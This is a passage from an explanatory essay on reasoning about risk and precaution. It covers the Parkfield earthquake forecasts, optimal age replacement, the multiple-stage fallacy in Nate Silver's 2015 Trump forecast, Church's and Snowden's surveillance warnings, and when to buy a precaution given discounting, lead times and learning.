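Jackson and Kagan also objected to the idea of a "characteristic" earthquake that recurs on a fault at about the same size. If Parkfield had one, earthquakes of magnitude 6 should be unusually common there compared with smaller ones. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) reproduces their count for 1967 to 2005, which shows no surplus of magnitude 6 earthquakes. Jackson and Kagan added that later versions of the model are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parameters.

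### What defenders of recurrence models reply

The 2004 Parkfield earthquake adds little support for the view that the recurrence model was sound and the forecast window was just too narrow. The earthquake did fall within a longer window. According to *Forecasting ability of a multi-renewal seismicity model for Italy* (2013), a working group on California earthquakes used a recurrence model in 1988 to give Parkfield a 90% chance of an earthquake between 1988 and 2018. But a constant rate of one earthquake every 22 years gives a 74% chance over the same thirty years.

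Another reply is that a strong earthquake at Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, altered the stress on the fault in May 1983 and may have delayed the next Parkfield earthquake by as much as a decade. Bakun and Lindh had said that its effect on the timing was unknown. However, ground surveys indicate that by 1987, with any effect from Coalinga included, the fault had built up as much strain as it released in 1966, and the next Parkfield earthquake was still seventeen years away.

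Tormann, Wiemer and Hardebeck (2012), in *Earthquake recurrence models fail when earthquakes fail to reset the stress field*, make a narrower claim that seems more promising. They used the ratio of small to larger earthquakes to gauge stress, and found that at Parkfield it stayed stable throughout the cycle. They concluded that the magnitude-6 earthquakes there don't fully unload the fault. If so, the time since the last one is a poor guide to how close the fault is to failing. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, further north, released a significant part of the stress on its stretch of fault. Elapsed time could therefore still be useful in places like that, although one contrasting case is weak evidence.

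The Parkfield dates also give the defenders some support. The six intervals up to 2004 total about 148 years, and the shortest is 12. If the earthquakes had come at random, with a constant average rate, six intervals with that total would have only about a 3% chance of all being at least 12 years long. But Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, asked whether selection could explain the pattern. Among many stretches of fault, a few will look regular by luck, and those are the ones seismologists are likely to pick out for study.

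By September 2026, Parkfield had gone another twenty-two years without a magnitude 6 earthquake. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) describes how the USGS is upgrading its instruments there for the next one. The upgrade makes sense even if the long wait hasn't made an earthquake more likely, because at the average rate since 1857 the chance of one in the next ten years is about a third, and instruments have to be in the ground beforehand to record it.

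Further south, the case for calling the San Andreas overdue is based on strain as well as elapsed time. Researchers estimate that the strain on key sections is at its highest in a thousand years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The San Andreas fault has gone ominously silent* (2026). Strain is better evidence than elapsed time because it is what should make an earthquake more likely. But Parkfield had recovered its strain by 1987, and anyone who then expected an earthquake within a year or two would have been wrong by more than a decade.

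### Replacing a part before it fails

Whether the rate rises also determines whether a renewing precaution is worth taking. Such a precaution resets an ageing process, as when a mechanic replaces a worn part. Reliability engineers have worked out when this is worthwhile.

Suppose that a planned replacement costs c₁ and a replacement after a failure costs more, c₂. The owner replaces each part when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. Between one new part and the next, the owner pays c₂ with probability F(T), the chance of a failure before age T, and otherwise pays c₁. The average time between replacements is the chance of survival, 1 − F(x), added up over every age from 0 to T. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, divide the average cost by the average time to get the long-run cost per unit of time:

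C(T) = [c₁(1 − F(T)) + c₂F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(x)) dx.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best age:

h(T)·∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(x)) dx − F(T) = c₁ / (c₂ − c₁).

The first term on the left is the number of failures the owner would expect per part if the rate had been h(T) from the beginning. The difference between that number and F(T), the number actually expected, measures how much worse the part is now than it has been over its life so far. The owner should replace the part when this difference reaches the ratio on the right, which is low when planned replacement is cheap compared with failure.

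At a constant rate there is no deterioration. The integral is F(T)/λ, and multiplying it by λ gives F(T), so the left side is zero at every age. The right side is always positive, so no finite age satisfies the condition. The cost per year becomes

C(T) = c₁λ/F(T) + (c₂ − c₁)λ,

which keeps falling as T increases. The cheapest policy is to leave a working part alone until it fails, because a new one is just as likely to fail tomorrow.

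Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen give an example in which a part's failure rate rises in proportion to its age, and a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. If the part lasts 8.9 years on average, the best age to replace it is 3.4 years. *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times* (Nakagawa and Zhao, 2013) gives the yearly cost of replacing at the best age as the extra cost of a failure multiplied by the failure rate at that age. If a planned replacement costs 1, this is about 0.61 a year, compared with 1.13 for always waiting until the part fails. If the failure rate were constant and the average life the same, waiting would still cost 1.13 a year, but replacing at 3.4 years would raise the cost to 1.37.

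A rising failure rate doesn't always justify replacing a part early, either. The rate has to climb high enough to justify the cost, and the owner has to know something about it. Fox found that an owner who is very unsure how fast a part wears may do best never to replace it early, even though replacing it at some finite age would be best if the owner knew the true rate.

A constant yearly chance of flooding is no argument against a lasting precaution such as a sea wall, which keeps protecting once built. If a flood would cost 100 million and a wall cuts the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%, the wall reduces expected losses by 900,000 a year, however long ago the last flood was. This doesn't settle when to pay for the wall.

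The same goes for the founder with a constant 5% chance of leaving each year. If the directors retire her because she has been there so long, they create a vacancy now, and her successor starts with the same 5% chance. A succession plan reduces the harm a vacancy would do whenever it comes. Replacing a working part that has a constant failure rate can still make sense if the new part has a sounder design and therefore a lower rate. That benefit would be the same if the old part had been installed yesterday.

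## Events that do harm only under further conditions

The founder's departure would cost the firm 50 million only if the board split, so even if the directors estimate the chance of a departure well, they have measured only part of the risk.

The expected loss over the decision window is then a product:

P(E) × P(C | E) × L.

P(E) is the chance that the event happens within the window, P(C | E) is the chance that the further condition holds if the event happens, and L is the harm when both are true. (If the event does a smaller harm L₀ even without the condition, one adds P(E) × P(not C | E) × L₀.)

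The probability of harm is the probability of the event multiplied by the probability that the further condition then holds, so even when the event is certain, the harm is no more likely than the condition. People often miss this and treat the harm as certain because the event is. "She will go one day, and then the heirs will tear the firm apart" uses "will" both for her death, which is certain, and for the breakup of the firm, which may be quite unlikely. The distinction hardly mattered for van Dantzig's dikes, because a sea that tops a dike floods whoever lives behind it.

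Suppose the directors put the chance of a split at 20%. A plan that removes the loss then saves an expected 10 million (20% of 50 million) when the founder goes. If the chance is 5%, the plan saves 2.5 million. The vacancy is equally certain in both cases. Treating the split as certain too would put the saving at 50 million, which is five times too high in the first case and twenty times too high in the second. Over ten years, the 40% chance of a vacancy reduces the expected savings to 4 million and 1 million before discounting. The first is above the plan's price of 2 million and the second is below it, though whether to buy the plan this year also depends on timing. The directors would probably learn more by finding out how well the heirs get on than by consulting another life table.

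The relevant chance of a split is the chance given a vacancy, in the circumstances in which vacancies actually occur. A board that works well while the founder is there to settle its quarrels may not work well without her. The chance also depends on how she leaves. If half of all vacancies are planned retirements, with a 2% chance of a split, and half are sudden deaths, with a 38% chance, the average is 20%. But a plan that takes effect only when she retires would prevent just one split in twenty.

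### Six stages of doom

Breaking a risk into factors can also make it look far too small. In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which the party would try to stop him. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's explanation that the number follows from a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 1.6% over all six.

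By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied only 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an Alignment Forum page on his criticism, concedes that a low estimate in August 2015 may have been right. Trump's nomination alone doesn't refute an estimate of 2%, since events with that chance happen one time in fifty. The clearer error was assuming that a candidate who had passed the first four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

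The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × …

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, in which case he passes each stage with probability 90%. Otherwise he is weak and passes each with probability 40%. Considered separately in advance, every stage has a 50% chance, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But his chance of passing all six is

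0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%,

seven times what six halves would give. Each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance at the next stage climbs from 50% at the start to 87% at the end. If he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%. These figures resemble those of 2016 only because the example has convenient numbers, but the mechanism is a plausible account of what happened.

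Winning can also directly make the next win easier. Princeton Election Consortium's *The GOP’s deadline problem* noted that Trump took 43% of New Hampshire's delegates with 36% of the vote, and estimated that 37% of the vote in South Carolina would win him more than 90% of its delegates. Sam Wang argued in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that by January Trump had lasted long enough for the delegate rules to favour him.

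A shared error can also make several upsets in a forecast more likely to happen together. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that polls underestimated Trump's support in key states by two to six percentage points in the November 2016 general election. If three states each have a 20% chance of an upset and the upsets are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. If a single polling error causes all three, the chance can be as high as 20%.

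Silver raised his estimate of Trump's chances as the campaign went on. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes him as listing 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% to 13% in early January. Four stages still lay ahead at that point, and a 50% chance at each would have given Trump only about 6% overall, so Silver had in effect already raised Trump's chances at the later stages to nearly 60% each. Inside Elections' *And the GOP Nominee Will Be…* reports that Sean Trende, another analyst, gave Trump 20% before the voting began, which works out at 67% a stage.

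In May 2016 Silver admitted that the early estimates were educated guesses, not the output of a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. If the chance is the same at each of the six stages, an overall probability of 10% to 15% requires 68% to 73% at each stage instead of 50%. Each increase looks modest, but together they make the overall probability six to ten times higher.

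### Omitted routes and cautious numbers

Yudkowsky named two problems besides the failure to use conditional probabilities. People may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also tend to assign middling probabilities, so a long list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%. For a combined probability of 50%, each stage would need about 93%, and someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to assign that to all ten.

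Giving every item on a list a cautious-sounding probability understates a risk when the items are conditions that must all be met for disaster to happen, and exaggerates it when they are separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. People are therefore tempted to list conditions if they oppose a precaution and routes if they support it.

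Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method goes too far, because the formula with conditional probabilities is true, and anyone who gives an overall probability is committed to some set of factors whether or not he writes them down. The blogger jefftk defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as a bad example. That post estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. jefftk replied that he had made each guess on the assumption that the earlier steps had gone well. For instance, he thought the final simulation of a brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out physical revival as a separate route because he gave it less than a 0.1% chance.

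He did accept the criticism that people struggle to imagine four surprising successes and then revise their beliefs as far as they would after really seeing them, and he trusted such estimates less because of it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a later post on LessWrong, goes further and claims that the estimates are systematically too low, even with conditional probabilities. But Yudkowsky's case rested on two examples, and jefftk pointed to a large class of successes in business, where companies routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares that get through each step. Those companies can usually measure the steps. Hellman's proposed Concocde calculation likewise took its rates from records of tyres and fuel tanks. Silver had no such measurements for his six estimates of one half, and without measurements, writing down more stages adds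 guesses but no information.

Several checks can catch the worst mistakes in a product of this kind:

- Read each probability with the words "given that everything before it has happened". If the number was chosen without them, choose it again.
- Ask how else the outcome could come about, and add the probability of those routes.
- Merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them as one. Anyone who would give a candidate with four wins better than a 25% chance of the nomination should not give him 50% at each of the last two stages.
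- Move every factor a little in the same direction, since the errors may have a common cause, and see whether the decision changes.
- Settle how probable the outcome must be to justify the precaution before doing the multiplication. jefftk did this with cryonics, so that he couldn't adjust the standard to suit the answer.

Decomposition can also expose inconsistencies in other people's forecasts. In April 2016 bettors gave Trump a 56% chance of winning the nomination and the convention a 63% chance of needing more than one ballot. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver's objection that these odds don't make much sense together. The convention had a 37% chance of ending on the first ballot. Even if Trump were certain to win in that case, he would also need about a 30% chance of winning a longer convention to reach 56% overall. Silver thought that was too generous to a candidate whom much of the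 party wanted to stop.

### Powers that pass to a worse leader

A common political argument has the same structure as the founder example. The argument is that a government holds some power that does little harm under its present leaders, but leaders change and someone worse will eventually hold it, so the country should restrict that power now.

Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho, made a well-known version of this argument in 1975, while he was leading a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. He said that the ability of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications "at any time could be turned around on the American people" (quoted by EFF, a digital rights group). If a dictator ever took charge, he said, the agencies' technology could enable the government to impose total tyranny, and "there would be no way to fight back" (quoted by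 the College of Wooster).

In a June 2013 interview transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists secret NSA documents that year, said that only policy restricted the agency's surveillance. He predicted that a new leader would be elected and would "flip the switch" because of some crisis or unforeseen threat, and that the people would be unable to oppose the resulting "turnkey tyranny".

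Snowden's warning, unlike Church's, has no "if" in it. It was almost certain that there would be a new leader, since the constitution barred Barack Obama from a third term. But it was not certain that the new leader would flip the switch, and Snowden treated the second event as if it followed from the first. He may have meant that some leader would do it eventually. If each new president had an independent 5% chance of flipping the switch, the chance that at least one would do so was 23% over the next five presidents and would pass 50% with the fourteenth. Beginning in 1945, the United States took eighty years to have fourteen presidents.

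The two men also had different events in mind. Church meant a dictator, a rare kind of leader who could do enormous harm. Snowden described a newly elected leader who wants more authority in a crisis, which is much more likely but need not lead to total tyranny. Combining the probability of Snowden's event with the harm of Church's will overstate the risk.

For the argument to justify a restriction, four things must be likely enough together:

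- The power still exists when the worse leader arrives.
- Someone who would misuse it takes office within the decision window.
- Laws, courts and officials fail to stop the misuse.
- The leader does more harm with the power than he could have done without it.

The power seems likely to last. Snowden said that the agencies' capacity to store data was growing every year. A dictator who did not inherit this power could build his own surveillance system, and East Germany's secret police managed with informers and paper files. But building a system takes time, and he could not go back and record what people had said before he took office. Snowden stressed that stored records let an official search through someone's past for grounds for suspicion. A collection that an honest government makes today is therefore useful to a dishonest one later, even if the later government could have built the same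 equipment itself.

The premise that the powers were harmless under existing leaders was false. According to the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*, the NSA obtained copies of many international telegrams from three telegraph companies between August 1945 and May 1975. From the early 1960s until 1973, it also picked out the international messages of Americans on a watch list. It had no warrants for either. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* says Church himself was on the list. At the committee's hearing on the NSA, Church said that an earlier administration and a former director of the agency had favoured using its technology against certain citizens at home (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*). Lacy (2019), in *Curtailment of the National Security State*, describes phone taps, opened mail and break-ins against people out of favour as commonplace for many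 decades. After Snowden's disclosures, a commentary on Common Dreams (2013) argued that the condition in Church's warning had been met.

The argument that a future dictator could abuse surveillance powers left out the fact that ordinary presidents and their officials were already misusing them. This misuse strengthens the case for restricting surveillance, whether or not a worse leader eventually comes to power.

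### Whether the law can be tightened later

A natural reply to Church and Snowden is that Congress can tighten the law when it needs to, and there is good evidence that it can. According to the Levin Center, Church's investigation was followed by permanent oversight committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977, and by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, which required agencies to get a special court's permission before putting Americans under surveillance. The investigating committee published six volumes of findings, although President Gerald Ford had wanted it to release only a summary. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

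Past surveillance also gives reason not to rely on later reform. The telegrams programme ran for nearly thirty years, although Congress already had a committee that was supposed to oversee the agencies. Church said the committee never really watched them. The telephone records that caused the outcry in 2013 were collected under a secret court order. Snowden was therefore wrong if he literally meant that policy was the only restraint, since there were legal limits too. But the law had allowed this collection.

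A better answer to the reply is that the worse leader would have a large say in whether any tightening happened. A president can veto bills, choose the agencies' heads, and keep much of what they do secret from the public. Both rounds of reform took place under presidents who eventually accepted them, so the reforms are weak evidence of what would happen under a president who did not.

This is the same mistake about dependence that Silver made when he multiplied six halves. The risk depends on how often oversight fails under a leader who is working to disable it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a leader who would misuse the powers, and that oversight fails 60% of the time under such a leader but 10% of the time under leaders in general. The risk is then 12%, whereas using the general failure rate would give 2%.

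A leader who could defeat a law passed later might also be able to defeat one passed now, so acting early helps only to the extent that undoing a restriction is harder than blocking one. In the American system, it usually is harder. A president can veto a new restriction, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each house, but he can't repeal an existing restriction by himself. He can still ignore it in secret, or find lawyers and judges who interpret it his way.

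### Choosing which link to break

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected loss. Reducing a 40% chance to 20% does as much good as reducing a 2% chance to 1%. The best precaution is therefore the one that reduces the expected loss most for its price, which may not be the one that targets the most likely event or condition, or the one that worries people most.

The founder's firm can't prevent the vacancy, but it can make a split less likely by agreeing on a successor, or reduce the loss if a split happens. Suppose a rule for breaking deadlocks costs half a million and halves the loss from a split, while the full plan still costs 2 million and removes the whole loss. With a 20% chance of a split, the rule saves an expected 5 million at the vacancy, and the plan saves another 5 million for an extra 1.5 million. With a 5% chance, the rule saves 1.25 million and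 the plan saves only another 1.25 million, which is less than the extra 1.5 million it costs, even if the founder leaves tomorrow.

A precaution also has to work under the conditions in which it will be needed. A fire alarm that runs on mains electricity may pass every test and then fail in a fire that cuts the supply. Two alarms on the same circuit are not much better than one. Similarly, an inspector whom the president can dismiss and a department whose head the president appoints offer little protection against a bad president, even if both work well under a good one.

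Church wanted to prevent misuse of the technology, but he did not ask for it to be dismantled. He told a television interviewer that the agencies must operate "within the law and under proper supervision". This approach kept whatever value the interceptions had and guarded against misuse by ordinary officials, but the protection still depended partly on future presidents. Collecting less, or deleting records sooner, depends less on who holds office. It also protects people from an analyst who picks the wrong target, a danger that Snowden mentioned and that doesn't require a bad leader. However, honest governments also lose the intelligence every year, whether or not a worse leader ever comes. A later president could restart the collection but could not recover the missing years unless the telephone companies had kept the records.

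## Acting now or waiting

The founder's succession plan costs 2 million. When she leaves, it saves an expected 10 million if the board has a 20% chance of splitting, or 2.5 million if the chance is 5%. Although both savings exceed the cost, the directors should not necessarily buy the plan now, because she may not leave for decades and the firm could use the 2 million for other things until then.

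### What a short delay gains and loses

Let K be the price of a lasting precaution, D the expected loss it saves when the event comes, r the yearly discount rate and h the hazard rate now. Suppose the owner means to buy sooner or later and thinks of putting it off for a short time dt. The delay has two effects:

- The owner keeps K a little longer, which is worth rK·dt.
- With probability h·dt, the event comes during the delay. The owner then loses D but no longer has any reason to pay K, so the net loss is D − K, and the expected loss is h(D − K)·dt.

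Waiting stops paying once the expected loss is as large as the interest, which happens when the hazard rate reaches

h = rK / (D − K).

An owner whose hazard is already above this threshold should buy today. If the hazard is below the threshold but rising, the owner should buy when it reaches the threshold.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule of this kind for animals, investors and anyone else who can take a smaller reward now or a larger one later. One should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, which includes any risk of losing the reward in the meantime. If both rates are constant, someone who has reason to wait today will have the same reason every day and will wait forever. Similarly, if a lasting precaution against a constant hazard is not worth buying now, it never will be. In that case the timing rule agrees with an ordinary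 comparison of costs and benefits, because the present value of the saving is D·h/(r + h), which exceeds K exactly when h is above the bar.

The rule uses today's hazard, not the probability that the event will ever happen. For an asteroid strike of a size that occurs about once in 100 million years, at a discount rate of 1%, a lasting defence is worth buying today only if it would prevent a loss of at least about a million times its price. It might meet that threshold if the strike would cause human extinction.

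The argument from eventual certainty comes closest to working for someone who doesn't discount the future. With r = 0, the minimum annual probability that justifies acting now is zero, so any precaution that costs less than it saves is worth buying immediately, however rare the event. This still requires the precaution to last until the event and its price to stay the same. If the price K falls by a proportion g each year, waiting a year saves gK as well as the interest, and the minimum probability becomes (r + g)K/(D − K).

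### When the rule fails

The derivation assumes a single event, full protection from the day of purchase onwards, no learning, and a hazard that doesn't fall.

If the event can recur, the owner still needs the precaution after the first time. A flood during the delay then causes the full loss D, and the yearly probability needed to justify building now drops to rK/D. A sea wall is therefore worth building as soon as it saves more in a year than the yearly interest on its price. The wall that reduced expected flood losses by 900,000 a year is worth building now at any price up to 18 million, if the discount rate is 5% and the hazard stays level. Van Dantzig's extra metre of dike cost 42 million guilders and saved about 35 million a year, so waiting would have been better only at an interest rate above 80%.

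The rule can be badly wrong when the hazard is falling. Suppose the founder has a 2% chance of leaving this year and, if they stay, will never leave. With 10 million at stake the bar is 1.25%, so under the rule the owner should buy now. But the plan costs 2 million and would save only 200,000 on average (2% of 10 million). The best choice is never to buy, which the rule leaves out because it only compares buying now with buying slightly later. When the hazard is falling, the owner has to compare buying now with never buying.

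### The founder verdict

With 10 million at stake, buying the plan now is better than waiting if the founder's chance of leaving exceeds 0.05 × 2/(10 − 2), or 1.25% a year. That chance is 5% a year, so the directors should buy it now. They don't need a precise discount rate, since waiting would be better only if the rate exceeded 20%.

With 2.5 million at stake, the threshold is 0.05 × 2/(2.5 − 2), or 20% a year. If the founder's rate stays at 5%, the directors should never buy the plan, because the present value of its saving is only 1.25 million. If her rate starts at 5% and grows by 10% a year, it reaches 20% after about fourteen years, and they should buy the plan then if she is still in post.

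But there is a 78% chance that she will have left by then. A policy of buying protection at a date when the event has probably already happened looks absurd. The expected costs in today's money show why it isn't:

| Policy | Losses before purchase | Price of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 0 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Buy after 14 years | 1,404,000 | 223,000 | 1,627,000 |
| Never buy | 1,639,000 | 0 | 1,639,000 |

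Buying now would cost 2 million and avoid losses worth 1.64 million. If the firm waits, the vacancy will probably come before it buys the plan, but nineteen vacancies in twenty do no harm, and the firm will then have saved the price of the plan. The chance that she leaves within fourteen years and the board splits is under 4%. If that happens, the decision to wait will have lost 50 million, though it will still have been reasonable. The table also shows that buying after fourteen years is only 12,000 better than never buying, so forgetting to buy then would make little difference.

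A precaution can be well worth its price but better bought later. For example, a younger founder's rate might start at 0.5% and grow at 10% a year, with 10 million at stake. The plan would save the firm 3.13 million in today's money, more than one and a half times its price. But her rate will take about nine years to reach the bar of 1.25%, and the expected cost of waiting until then is 1.73 million, which is 265,000 less than the cost of buying the plan today.

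These calculations leave out the harm an unprotected firm suffers before any vacancy. Lenders may charge it more, and good managers may leave. Tannira and Bettencourt model dread similarly, as a harm that accumulates while a person waits for a loss, and find that strong enough dread makes it sensible to take the loss at once. If being unprotected costs the firm w a year, the directors should buy once h(D − K) + w reaches rK. With 2.5 million at stake and a 5% hazard, w would have to reach 75,000 a year to justify buying now.

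### Precautions that take time to work

A new contract with a successor may take effect the day the directors sign it, but training an heir might take five years. Let L be the lead time, and suppose that the firm pays when it places the order. It should order once

e^(−rL) · S · h(t + L) · D ≥ (r + h(t)) · K,

where S is the chance of getting through the lead time without the event. Ordering slightly later leaves the firm exposed slightly longer at the far end of the lead time, which is why the left side contains the hazard at t + L. The right side is the gain from ordering later. It consists of the interest on K and the chance that the event comes before the firm has paid. With no lead time, this reduces to the earlier rule.

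When the hazard is rising, h(t + L) is higher than h(t), so the firm should usually order earlier. For the younger founder, a five-year lead time moves the best order date from 9.2 years to 6.9. The shift is only 2.3 years because paying early costs interest and the firm may pay for a plan that comes too late. If the firm pays only on completion, and only if she is still there, it should order the full five years earlier, after 4.2 years.

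A lead time can weaken the case for a precaution rather than favour ordering it early. At a constant hazard, there is no higher rate to prepare for, so the delay only makes the precaution less valuable. A plan whose benefit barely exceeds its cost may then not be worth buying. In the ageing founder's case, with 2.5 million at stake, a plan that takes just six months to prepare and must be paid for in advance is never worth ordering. By the time her departure rate is high enough to justify the expense, she is too likely to leave before the plan is ready.

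### What waiting teaches

So far we have assumed that the directors learn nothing while they wait. Suppose instead that they will find out more about the heirs within a year. The founder's rate is still constant at 5%, and the chance of a split is 20% before the news arrives. The plan is then worth buying whenever the chance of a split is above 8%. News that might move the chance to 10% or 30% has no value to the directors because they would buy the plan either way, so they should buy it now.

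News that settles the question is another matter. Say there is a 20% chance that the directors learn that the board will certainly split and an 80% chance that they learn that it won't. Buying now is worth 5 million less the price, or 3 million. If the directors wait and learn that a split is certain, the plan is worth 25 million less the price, or 23 million. Allowing for the 5% chance that the founder leaves first and for a year's discounting, waiting is worth

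0.20 × 23 × 0.95/1.05 ≈ 4.2 million.

The better choice for this founder therefore changes from buying now to waiting a year. Waiting carries an expected loss of about half a million, but it will probably save the price of an unnecessary plan. If the yearly chance of a vacancy were above about 18%, buying now would be better even if perfect information were due in a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI development: a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only if it removes more future hazard than people face while learning.

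The directors may learn nothing about the heirs just by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt new technology, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, in which a firm spends a limited amount to learn about itself before it commits. The founder could run a pilot by taking three months' leave. If this cost 100,000 and immediately showed how the board behaves without her, it would be worth 0.20 × 23 − 0.1, or 4.5 million, more than either buying now or waiting a year. In practice, a short leave would be a less reliable test than this calculation assumes, since everyone would know she was coming back.

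The directors who gave even odds to constant vacancy rates of 10% and 0.1% a year can also learn from years without a vacancy. If 10 million is at stake, their estimate falls below the bar of 1.25% after about twenty such years. Watching for a few years before deciding would not help them, because their estimate can only fall while nothing happens, and only a vacancy would prove them wrong. The best choice is therefore to buy the plan now or never, and buying now is better because it saves 3.4 million on average. Directors who had already let twenty quiet years pass would be right not to buy it.

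### Damage and money that nobody can get back

New information matters more when one of the choices is hard to reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this gives a reason to protect the environment now. In an invented example that ignores discounting, a power company can dam a valley today or in ten years. A dam built today earns 4 million in the first ten years, and a dam built at either date earns 60 million after that. There is an even chance that the valley holds a plant of great medical value. After the first ten years, the undammed valley is worth 100 million if it holds the plant and nothing if it doesn't.

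- If nobody will learn about the plant in time, the company should build now. It earns 64 million, compared with 60 million if it builds later and an expected 50 million if it never builds.
- If botanists will have the answer in ten years, the company should wait. It will then either keep the valley for 100 million or dam it for 60 million, an average of 80 million.
- If the company could later remove the dam and restore the valley for nothing, it should build now even though botanists are going to report. It would earn the 4 million and still have the choice, for a total of 84 million.

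The precaution is to leave the valley alone for ten years, at a cost of 4 million in lost income. It is worth taking only because the company will learn the botanists' answer and couldn't undo the dam once it was built. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and the extra 20 million that the answer adds to the value of waiting is called a quasi-option value.

Money spent on a precaution may be just as hard to recover. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) opens with a survey of this literature, which lists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck among the economists who emphasised this opposing irreversibility. If a government builds pollution-control equipment and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it can't recover the money. In Kolstad's 1996 model, where society can't reduce its pollution controls from one period to the next, the prospect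 of learning is a reason to spend less on them now. The directors who wait for news about the heirs are relying on the same effect, since they could never get their 2 million back once they had spent it.

Both effects favour keeping options open. That means taking precautions now when the damage is irreversible, but waiting when the spending is. The swine flu campaign of 1976 involved both kinds of irreversibility, since money spent on unused vaccine was wasted and an injection could not be undone.

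### When expected learning calls for more caution

In the valley example, the choice is whether to build. Many other decisions are about how much to do, such as how much fossil fuel to burn or how much of a possibly toxic chemical to use, and the harm depends on the total used over time. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that face the same risk of this kind, to find which should use less in the first period. In one society, scientists will report on the danger before people decide how much to use in the second period. The other will get no report.

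A society that expects a report on the danger can match its later use to what the report finds, so it expects to be better off and has less need to save for the future. But its later exposure will also depend on those findings, and this makes its future more variable and gives it a reason to hold back now, much as a household saves more when its income becomes less secure.

Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value what they consume after damage. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save against future risks. Gollier and colleagues find that the society expecting a report should use less now if

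P ≥ 2A,

and more if P is below 2A. This holds for small risks and for risks with just two possible outcomes. For larger and more complicated risks, the answer can go either way unless the utility function belongs to a special family.

If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, a standard assumption, then A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the prospect of a report makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares compared with bonds would require a value of around 30. When γ is above 1, as it is for much of that range, expecting better science is a reason to use more of the substance now.

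They then add the irreversibility studied by Arrow, Fisher and Henry, by assuming that nobody can remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays. When P is at least 2A, this constraint reinforces the effect of prudence. In their example with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative report they considered cuts first-period use from 10 to 4, or to below 2 with the constraint. With γ = 2 the two effects conflict, so better information sometimes lowers use and sometimes raises it.

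This result shows only whether the prospect of learning should make people take more precaution than they otherwise would, not whether a danger deserves any precaution. A society with γ = 2 may still have strong reasons to cut its use of a toxic substance today. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, list people's dislike of unknown odds as another possible reason to act before the science is settled.

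### How much delay a better estimate is worth

An exercise in Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, sets the value of information directly against the cost of delay. A planner has to decide how far to cut emissions without knowing the climate's sensitivity, meaning how much warming follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The planner can act now on the average estimate m, or wait for a signal that will reduce the variance of the estimate by V. Cutting a share μ of emissions costs θμ² now and (θ + η)μ² later, and the damage that remains is α times the sensitivity times (1 − μ). The expected cost of waiting minus the expected cost of acting now is

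(α²/4) · [m²/θ − (m² + V)/(θ + η)].

Scheidegger calls this the value of waiting, but a positive number favours acting now. If delay adds nothing to the price of cutting emissions, η is zero and the expression is −α²V/(4θ), so waiting is better whenever the signal carries any information. The sign changes when

η/θ = V/m².

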